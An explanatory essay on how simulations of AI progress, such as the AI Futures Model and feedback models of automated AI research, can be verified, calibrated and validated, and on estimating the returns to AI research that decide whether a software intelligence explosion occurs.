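# Validating simulations of AI trajectories that have no historical precedent

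## AI trajectory models and what it means to validate one

An AI trajectory model is a set of equations or rules that projects how artificial intelligence might develop over years or decades. Researchers build these models to estimate when AI will take over a given kind of work, how fast it will improve afterwards, and how that will affect investment and economic output. Much of the interest comes from the possibility that AI will become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. AI already does part of this research at the leading companies, but nobody has seen it done without people. The models therefore describe a transition with no earlier case to check them against.

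One of the most detailed AI trajectory models is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When the group revised the model in August 2026, one author's settings gave about a 70% chance of reaching that point by January 2030, which the author judged too confident and lowered to 60%. Some months earlier, the group had announced that its median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than in its April 2025 model, and that changes to the modelling accounted for more of the shift than new evidence about AI did. What kind of claim is "70% by January 2030", and what would count as support for it?

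### The models

The AI Futures Model is a feedback model, a simulation of stocks and flows whose outputs return as inputs. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of chips in the world or the body of known training methods, and a flow is the rate at which a stock changes. Better AI systems speed up research, research adds to the known methods, and those methods yield better systems. In an agent-based model, by contrast, separate actors such as companies, investors and states each follow rules, and the overall outcome arises from their interaction. A feedback model of an AI race might have one number for total spending, while an agent-based model would have each company set its own budget after looking at its rivals.

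The main AI examples are all feedback models, though they answer rather different questions:

- Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value) to AI that could automate all of them.
- *GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, links investment in AI to the automation of work, and automation to economic growth, which pays for more investment.
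- Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimated how far and how fast AI would improve through better algorithms alone, with no additional hardware.
- The AI Futures Model gives dates for the Automated Coder and for later milestones, up to AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.
- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

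### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Developers can build a better system by using more compute or by finding methods that need less of it. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second kind of improvement, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on the standard test of text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

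Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient raises its effective compute thirtyfold. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that full automation of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation.

The multiplication assumes that better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that estimates pretraining progress at about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 times at small ones. If that is right, algorithmic efficiency has no single value, and a model in which algorithms improve quickly while compute stays fixed may include gains that are only possible with more compute. The result also depends on how "a fixed level of capability" is measured. Partly for this reason,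 the AI Futures Project now displays its results by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In August 2026 the group put the current score at 161, rising by about 15 points a year.

The last term, elasticity, comes from economics. It is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute for experiments led to 0.4% more algorithmic progress, the elasticity would be 0.4. Elasticities determine how strongly each link in a feedback loop passes on a change. They can also vary, so a value estimated over a doubling of compute may be badly wrong after a hundredfold increase.

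### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the code solves the model's equations. This takes knowledge of software and mathematics but, in principle, not of AI. Validation means showing that the model is good enough for a stated purpose, which depends on what AI is like.

The AI Futures Project's account of its corrections includes an example of each problem. Its April 2025 model had a bug in how it interpolated the research speed-up between present-day AI and a full replacement for human coders, which verification could have caught. The model also unintentionally assumed that algorithmic progress never got harder, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Debugging would not have found this mistake, because the code implemented the assumption correctly. The AI Futures Project attributes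 about two of the roughly five years by which the date moved to these faults and an interpolation method it later judged too optimistic.

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model matches observed data or accepted estimates. The August 2026 revision illustrates this with a simplified model that has only three parameters: today's coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers), the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived. One author set these at 2, five months and 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

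The number for today is the author's judgment, based on weighing a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with estimates as low as 1.04, against a survey in which Anthropic's own staff reported about 4. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate. A value of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but so is 1.5 or 3. The problem is larger in the full model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of them rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

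A calibrated model fits the present because somebody adjusted it until it did, so a good fit doesn't establish that the model is useful for a particular purpose. People who build feedback simulations have long treated fit and usefulness as separate questions. *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) defines validation as "establishing confidence in the usefulness of a model with respect to its purpose." System dynamics is the school of stock-and-flow simulation that grew out of Jay Forrester's work around 1960. In a 1980 passage quoted in Bassi's *Reflections on the Validity of T21 and PCM*, Forrester and Peter Senge wrote that the aim was to transfer confidence in a model's soundness and its usefulness as a policy tool. Bassi also quotes a 1996 article in which Barlas argued that if validity is usefulness for a purpose, then judging a model involves judging whether the purpose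 is worth having.

Barlas wanted models to produce "right behavior for the right reasons", so he put tests of a model's structure before tests of its output. By that standard, showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relation refutes the model, even if its output matches the historical record. The assumption that research never gets harder would probably fail such a test, since Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress took ever more research effort. Other equations have less evidence to be tested against. Cunningham and colleagues concede that how human researchers, AI and experimental compute combine to produce progress is poorly understood. Structure tests can rule out a bad equation for that relationship, but they can't choose between two plausible ones.

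The philosopher Wendy Parker develops the idea of fitness for purpose further in *Model Evaluation* (2020), where she argues that a model has to suit its user, the method and the circumstances as well as the system it represents. Her running example is a model of the Rhine delta built to rank water policies through the end of this century. The model had to be coarse because its developers needed to run a great many policies through it in a limited time. A more realistic model that took a week per run would have been worse for the job.

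On this view, different AI models need different tests. GATE computes all the investment in the economy as if one benevolent planner had chosen it to maximise the value of consumption. This suits its purpose, which is to explore how investment, automation and growth constrain one another, but it would be a poor way to predict what rival companies will spend next year. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Showing that one of those numbers is off by half would therefore damage the model far less than showing that it omits something that prevents a software intelligence explosion altogether.

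### Three meanings of "no precedent"

Critics often object that the trajectories these models simulate have no precedent. They may mean that no one has observed the conditions being modeled, that a parameter has not been measured, or that the event cannot be repeated. Each problem calls for a different remedy.

An unobserved regime is a state of the system that has never occurred, such as AI research with no human researchers. An estimate that is accurate for the past can be wrong in such a regime. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method is exact only while progress is steady, and they don't expect it to hold if feedback pushes progress off its steady path. It would help to have evidence that the underlying mechanism stays the same in the new regime.

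Some parameters are missing simply because no one has published or collected the data. Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" on how much extra research effort a more capable AI brings, though their result depends on this elasticity. They instead solved for the value that self-sustaining acceleration would require, which was about 15% more research effort for each additional ECI point, against a rough estimate of 9% for the recent past. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose". The share of research spending that AI companies devote to running AI models as researchers is also missing, but the companies' accountants could presumably supply it quickly. Missing data is the most tractable of the three problems, and the paper includes a wish list of data for the companies to release.

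The transition will also happen only once, if it happens. Parker distinguishes a model's success in a single use from its reliability across a type of use. Forecasters can check a storm-surge model against many hurricanes and count how often it was right, but no one can do this for a model of the Automated Coder's arrival. Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with parameter values drawn from probability distributions, doesn't solve this problem, because the runs only sample what the modelers already believe. The best substitute is what Parker calls indirect testing, in which evaluators see how the model performs in other situations and judge how far those results carry over. That judgment can be very hard, and a model's past successes may have little bearing on a new use.

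### Four kinds of claim

Claims made with these models range from very weak to very strong, and stronger claims need more evidence. The three-number model of coding uplift can illustrate the whole range.

The most modest claim is a logical consequence of assumptions. If uplift minus one starts at 1, doubles every five months and has to reach 19, it gets there in about 21 months. Establishing this requires a correct derivation or verified code, but no evidence about AI. The same goes for the central theorem of Cunningham and colleagues, that progress accelerates by itself when the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds a threshold. Such results can be valuable because they identify which quantities to measure, but no observation could show them to be false.

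A conditional projection ties a model's symbols to real quantities and dates. For example, if uplift was 2 in August 2026 and the doubling time holds, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. Someone making such a projection doesn't claim that the conditions are true, but does need to list all of them and give some reason to think they could hold together. Listing every condition is harder than it seems. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming that they did not. The group has since decided to project what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

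A probability statement such as "70% by January 2030" needs much more support, including grounds for the distribution assigned to each parameter and for how the parameters vary together. It also needs an allowance for the chance that the equations are wrong, which running the model cannot supply. That allowance is why the 70% was cut to 60%. Another author had made a similar adjustment in December 2025, moving a median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Both adjustments seem wise, but they are personal judgments, so the final forecasts are only partly results of the simulations.

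A forecast states what will actually happen, without conditions, so it has to account for wars, recessions and regulators. Supporting one requires a record of how well the same method's earlier predictions matched events, and an argument that the record still applies in the new regime. By this standard, the percentages that the AI Futures Project calls forecasts are conditional probabilities, a choice the group defends as more informative. The distinction matters most when the inputs change. Davidson's 2023 model, with the settings he chose, put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated inputs gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 2040 date was not wrong as a conditional projection, because its conditions did not hold, but by the updated estimate, anyone who planned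 around it as a forecast would have been off by about a decade.

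## The feedback loop and the threshold that decides its course

Most of the AI trajectory models centre on the same feedback loop between AI and AI research. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a comparison that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The derivation also shows what someone would have to measure, and how precisely, to predict which will happen.

### The research law

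The economist Charles Jones proposed the underlying equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, R for research effort and dA/dt for the speed at which A rises. Leaving out a constant, the law is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Developers can make each discovery only once, and they have already taken some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

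Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant when the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2.

If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress slows down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = C × A. Putting this into the law gives:

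dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β), and there are three possible regimes:

- If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before, and progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is steady exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is a software intelligence explosion.

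Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one AI system writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of systems. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If it rises by only half, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers needed.

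### Ten doublings

A numerical example shows the consequences of a small difference in r. If β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Growth in A in the first year | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.7-fold | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | 4-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
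| 1.2 | 4.5-fold | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. At r = 0.8, the doublings keep getting longer. Yet the first year looks much the same in both cases. Published estimates of recent algorithmic progress, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole development process. With measurements this imprecise, a year of data would not be enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom one.

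Estimating r from the past doesn't currently solve the problem either. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A simulation that uses the central estimate produces an explosion, while one that uses a slightly lower value produces a fade. Both can match the historical growth rate, and there is no evidence to decide between them.

How much this matters depends on the question. The values r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 also lie on opposite sides of the threshold. With the same first doubling, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take 70 months at r = 0.95 and 52 months at r = 1.05, a gap that is probably acceptable to somebody planning for that gain. At r = 1.05 the infinite series of doublings takes nearly 15 years, which leaves plenty of time for r to change. So evidence might support a rough claim about the first few years after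 full automation but be far too weak to show that progress will accelerate without limit.

Converting r to dates raises further problems, because growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β, and the pace also depends on the size of each. Forethought left out duplication by setting λ to 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. Under that rule, ten doublings take 148 months at r = 0.8 and 38 at r = 1.2. The threshold stays in the same place, but the slow case gets more than two years longer.

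The exponents may not stay constant either. Forethought expects r to fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, though it sees no reason to think those limits lie just above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. λ might fall earlier. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that ways of dividing up research have mostly kept pace with the supply of researchers, but that limits on dividing it up may matter much more if automation makes the supply grow extremely quickly. If so, a value of λ estimated from years in which research teams doubled or tripled is weak evidence of its value when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

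### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the threshold so that it doesn't depend on the Jones equation. They draw the system as a diagram with arrows from inputs to outputs, and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The total elasticity is the sum of the strengths of all the loops that run from A back to improvements in A, and progress accelerates by itself if this total is above 1.

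The Jones law with AI researchers has two such loops. In the first, which has strength 1−β, existing algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is. In the second, which has strength λ, better algorithms mean more AI researchers, who produce more improvements. The strengths add up to 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r = λ/β does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses r for this total, so its values aren't comparable with λ/β, although both equal 1 at the threshold.

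You can apply the general rule by measuring how strong a loop is, without a theory of why it is strong, but the measurement applies only to the system as it is now.

Tadepalli's model illustrates how the elasticities might change. The step R = C × A treats AI progress as a supply of more copies, which he finds implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading AI scientist. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is divided among more tasks, leaving less for each.

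Each kind of progress has its own returns in this model, and acceleration lasts only if both are above 1. This rule is consistent with adding up loops. At any moment, the effect of better technology on research is roughly a weighted average of the two channels, and the weight shifts towards the lagging channel until it alone decides the outcome. A total elasticity above 1 today could therefore reflect rapid progress in one channel that the other will later hold back. AI research never becomes fully automated in this model, but it can still explode if the share of tasks that needs people shrinks fast enough.

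### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that starts and then stalls a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose that training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that step nine times as efficient cuts total compute from 2 units to about 1.1, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. The improved step now uses only a tenth of the total, and even eliminating its compute use entirely would only double overall efficiency unless the other step also improved.

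Natural ceilings have the same effect. If a piece of low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as reducing the cost of running models, and less with new architectures, where checking takes many. If they are right, the early record of AI-driven research will come disproportionately from the areas where AI is strongest, and a modeller who extrapolates from it will overestimate how long the acceleration lasts. The modeller could also underestimate it, since AI might start to improve the lagging step just as the spurt fades.

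A burst of algorithmic progress may also never reach the rest of the economy, because the loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which these capabilities accelerate while broader ones do not, perhaps because training data for other work is scarce.

### Compute and money as further loops

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but better AI also earns money, which buys chips and data that make AI better still. Several stocks then grow together, so a single total elasticity for A no longer describes the system. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for this case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. It uses a table of elasticities for the effect of each stock on additions to itself and to every other stock. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue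 is above 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, including those that pass through more than one stock.

Two feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. In an invented example with two stocks, 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, and 1% more compute raises the rate of compute accumulation by 0.6%. Both figures are below 1, so neither loop would sustain acceleration alone. If 1% more compute also raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.4%, and 1% more efficiency raises the rate of compute accumulation by 0.3%, the matrix of these four effects has a dominant eigenvalue of about 1.06, and the system accelerates. With two stocks that each fall short of 1, the system accelerates if the product of the cross-links (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) exceeds the product of the shortfalls (0.2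 × 0.4 = 0.08).

A model without compute or economic loops can therefore predict the wrong course even if its estimate of r is perfect. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. That projection depends on many assumptions. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the economic loops add five elasticities, including the response of economic output to AI capabilities, and the calculation assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output. More loops make the model more complete, but each adds parameters that no one has measured well.

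### Delay

None of these conditions specifies how long a trip round the loop takes. Ord gives a range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around it, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. He calls this interval the generation time and shows that it decides whether growth can become infinite. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the vertical line at 46 months in the r = 1.2 example disappears. Growth can still outpace any exponential, and it may settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter.

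Forethought had argued that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use part of the gain to cut a training run to a third of its length and the rest to build a better system. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could repeat this until generation times approached zero. Forethought also expects physical limits to intervene, so their practical disagreement is about how short the loop can get. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times. He also notes that no finite record of returns can show whether growth becomes infinite, because that depends on how returns behave as A increases without limit.

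*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines a threshold and a delay in a model of a single actor, such as one company with its staff, AI systems and computers. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply the company can complete a fixed set of research tasks. Three quantities determine what happens to a small improvement. The recursive gain, a, is how much the improvement could raise later research productivity. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The frontier hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. The reproduction number is χa/σ. As in an epidemic, a small improvement multiplies over successive cycles if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

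The reproduction number equals r if capability is the logarithm of A and the Jones law holds, because the surviving gain χa then equals λ and σ equals β. Burtsev adds a way to separate the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. In his basic model, more spending or more staff speeds up everything, including the rate at which research gets harder, and leaves the reproduction number unchanged. The speed of progress therefore does not establish whether the threshold has been crossed.

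The delay limits how fast a small lead can grow, however quickly the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the lead grows by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 44% a year. Just past the threshold, at a reproduction number of 1.05, Burtsev's formula gives growth of about 0.4% a year with the starting speed from his reference scenario. That is too slow to notice on a benchmark chart. To detect the crossing, an observer would have to measure how much each round of improvement helps the next and how much harder the research has become.

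Burtsev also simulated the interval between two milestones, roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Without feedback, the interval was 72 years. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never exceeded 0.2, cut it to 53 years. With stronger feedback, the reproduction number peaked at only about 1.06 and fell back below 1 before human-level AI arrived, yet the interval shrank to 12 years. The strongest feedback cut it to less than six months. These results suggest that feedback can greatly speed up progress without crossing the threshold, and that a brief crossing can keep progress faster after it ends. But Burtsev had no direct estimates of the gain, the surviving share or the hardness, and chose their values to produce distinct patterns, so the intervals illustrate the mechanism and are not evidence about dates.

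## Estimating the returns to AI research from the labs' own record

Nobody can observe r directly, because it is a ratio of two exponents that describe algorithmic efficiency, which has no natural unit. Measuring r cleanly would require taking two identical AI companies, doubling the research effort at one, and seeing how much further its algorithms got. But there is only one history, in which staff, chips and methods all grew at once.

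People also did nearly all the research in that history, but the models require an estimate of the returns to research done by AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort, and assume that it acts on existing algorithms in the same way whatever its composition. This lets them use the record of mostly human research to predict the returns to AI research. It is hard to see another way to start, but the predictions could be wrong if AI turns out to be good at different parts of research from people.

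### The growth-ratio method

Call the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency g_A and that of research effort g_R. On a balanced growth path, which is a period when both growth rates are constant, the research law requires that:

λ × g_R = β × g_A

Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If both triple, r is 1. The method is attractive because it needs only these two growth rates and neither of the exponents.

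This estimate goes wrong when growth isn't steady. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. Then effort starts growing ninefold a year, which doubles g_R. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth drops to 0.5 at once, recovers to 0.75 after six months and reaches 0.9 after a year. Anyone who measured the ratio during that year would conclude that returns had fallen, although r was still 1. If λ and β were both 0.5, the recovery would take twice as long.

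### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. They take the gain in capabilities, subtract what the extra training compute would explain, and credit the rest to algorithms. Errors in the compute figures therefore cause errors in the estimate. If a company used half the compute outsiders assumed, its algorithms were twice as efficient as they estimated. This matters more now because little public data exists on the training compute of models released since 2024.

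Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of yearly progress. Ho and others (2024) estimated threefold progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and others (2025) estimated 3.5-fold for the whole development process, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. Both of these cover the whole process, so the gap between them can't come from one study covering only pretraining. With the same denominator, the higher figure gives an r almost twice as large.

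Existing estimates of r for AI research mostly use training efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that inference efficiency, the output per unit of compute when a trained model runs, corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce. Better training efficiency gives a company smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, so using it requires a guess about how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is equivalent to.

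Tadepalli tries to fix this in an October 2026 estimate, the most recent discussed here. His main input is the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Gundlach and others inferred this from the prices of openly released models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and found a 3.2-fold improvement per year. Because the data cover few models and a short period, Tadepalli gives this figure half the weight and splits the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. He then divides the result by staff growth at the leading labs, about 2.4-fold per year.

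Doing the division separately for each of his four sources shows how much the pooling hides:

- Inference prices give an r of 1.36.
- Pretraining compute for language models gives 1.15.
- Training compute for image recognition gives 1.07.
- Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale give 0.10.

Tadepalli's central estimate from pooling is 1.07, but 0.10 falls well outside the 95% interval around it. He set the spread of efficiency growth by averaging the uncertainty of the individual sources, which leaves out the disagreement between them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

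### What counts as research effort

Measuring the denominator is harder, because research effort has several inputs that grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, because a company that wanted the most research for its money would shift money between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of progress. At that point, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals the input's share of spending. If companies misjudge what is useful, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than each input's actual contribution.

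The quality of the data varies widely by ingredient. Staff numbers at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include people who do no research. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. A study of OpenAI found that about 90% of its 2024 research compute went to experiments and the rest to final training runs, and estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Nobody outside the labs knows how the compute for experiments is divided. To estimate the growth of compute, Cunningham and colleagues use the growth in all AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year. There are no data on the share of compute that companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

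An alternative would be to adjust total research spending for inflation in input prices. This avoids having to know the shares, but there is no published series of spending over time. There is also no suitable price index, since the price of compute falls quickly and salaries don't.

The table gives the value of r for several combinations. The fivefold-growth column is hypothetical and represents a lab whose use of AI researchers is growing fast enough to matter.

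| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples | r if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the growth ratio as one part of a test of whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They rewrite their feedback condition as a product of three terms, which has to exceed 1:

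returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because efficiency triples each year, and staff and chips roughly triple too. Tripling is the top of the range for staff. If staff only doubled and made up a third of spending, r would be about 1.14, so the growth rate chosen for staff matters less than the choice of numerator. They leave out inference because they think its share of spending is probably still small, and they note that the estimate of threefold progress also dates from 2024.

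The last term comes from scores on the ECI. Across models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with about 6.5 more ECI points, so a tenfold increase goes with about 15. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to compute 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score exactly as more compute does, which would not hold for algorithms that work best at large scale. They also treat the 6.5 as constant, which seems reasonable because the score has looked roughly linear in the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude.

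That leaves the middle term to solve for. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, which gives the threshold of about 15% more research effort per ECI point. An extra ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort when r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

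For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, to Opus 4.8. They assume no uplift at the start, because early studies had not found a clear benefit from AI coding help, and a fourfold uplift at the end, based on the survey of Anthropic's staff. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The uplift would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

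Several things could make the 9% wrong:

- The survey measures how much faster people do their own tasks, and human labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.
- The likely overestimate in that survey also makes 9% too high.
- The survey comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the ECI score may not refer to the same level of capability.
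- The figure is an average over the whole period. If uplift had gone from 2 to 4 over only the last four points, the recent rate would be about 17%, which is above the threshold.

I worry less about the last possibility when correcting past estimates than I would when forecasting. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because better models have been adding more to research productivity than earlier ones did.

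The conclusion that progress was not yet accelerating by itself also depends on the assumed return, r, of 1. If each ECI point brings 9% more effort, the threshold for self-acceleration falls below 9% once r exceeds about 1.8, and Ho's tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress implies an r of 2.1. However, the inputs must be consistent with each other. The ECI rises by about 15 points a year, and training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve tenfold a year, each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds only about 3.9 points, not 6.5. That puts the threshold at about 12%, still above 9%. With threefold algorithmic progress, the threshold is about 17%. The conclusion is therefore more robust than the estimate of r.

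Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the middle term, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to inference by a measure of how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies. That measure is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the ECI scale, based on older data. Inference would then have to take up at least half of research spending to reach the threshold, and practically all of it if the measure is 0.15. Even 9% would imply an inference share of about 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues think inference spending is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is another reason to suspect that 9% is too high.

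### The hundredfold rise in coding inference

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it cannot now exceed 100%. Even from such a small base, growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a balanced path.

Suppose that inference grew from a thousandth to a tenth of research spending over the six months, while everything else kept tripling each year. Using the spending shares at the end of the period, research effort would be growing at about 2.0 a year, because inference's small share is multiplied by its very high growth rate. If efficiency still tripled each year, r would be about 0.5. Averaged over the six months, when inference's share was mostly tiny, effort would have grown at about 1.3 a year and r would be about 0.85. On a balanced path, the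 choice of window would make no difference.

A low ratio could mean that returns are falling, or only that efficiency hasn't caught up with the extra effort. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing whether algorithmic progress is speeding up. The weights are also a problem. If an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, then a 100-fold rise in that share means that the way inputs combine to produce research has changed, and the old record would describe a process the company no longer uses.

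OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time had been below that of the staff. At $600 a day, inference comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, which is no longer negligible next to a salary. But OpenAI published no spending shares, and its own cost is presumably lower than the price to customers, so we can't calculate the missing share from these figures.

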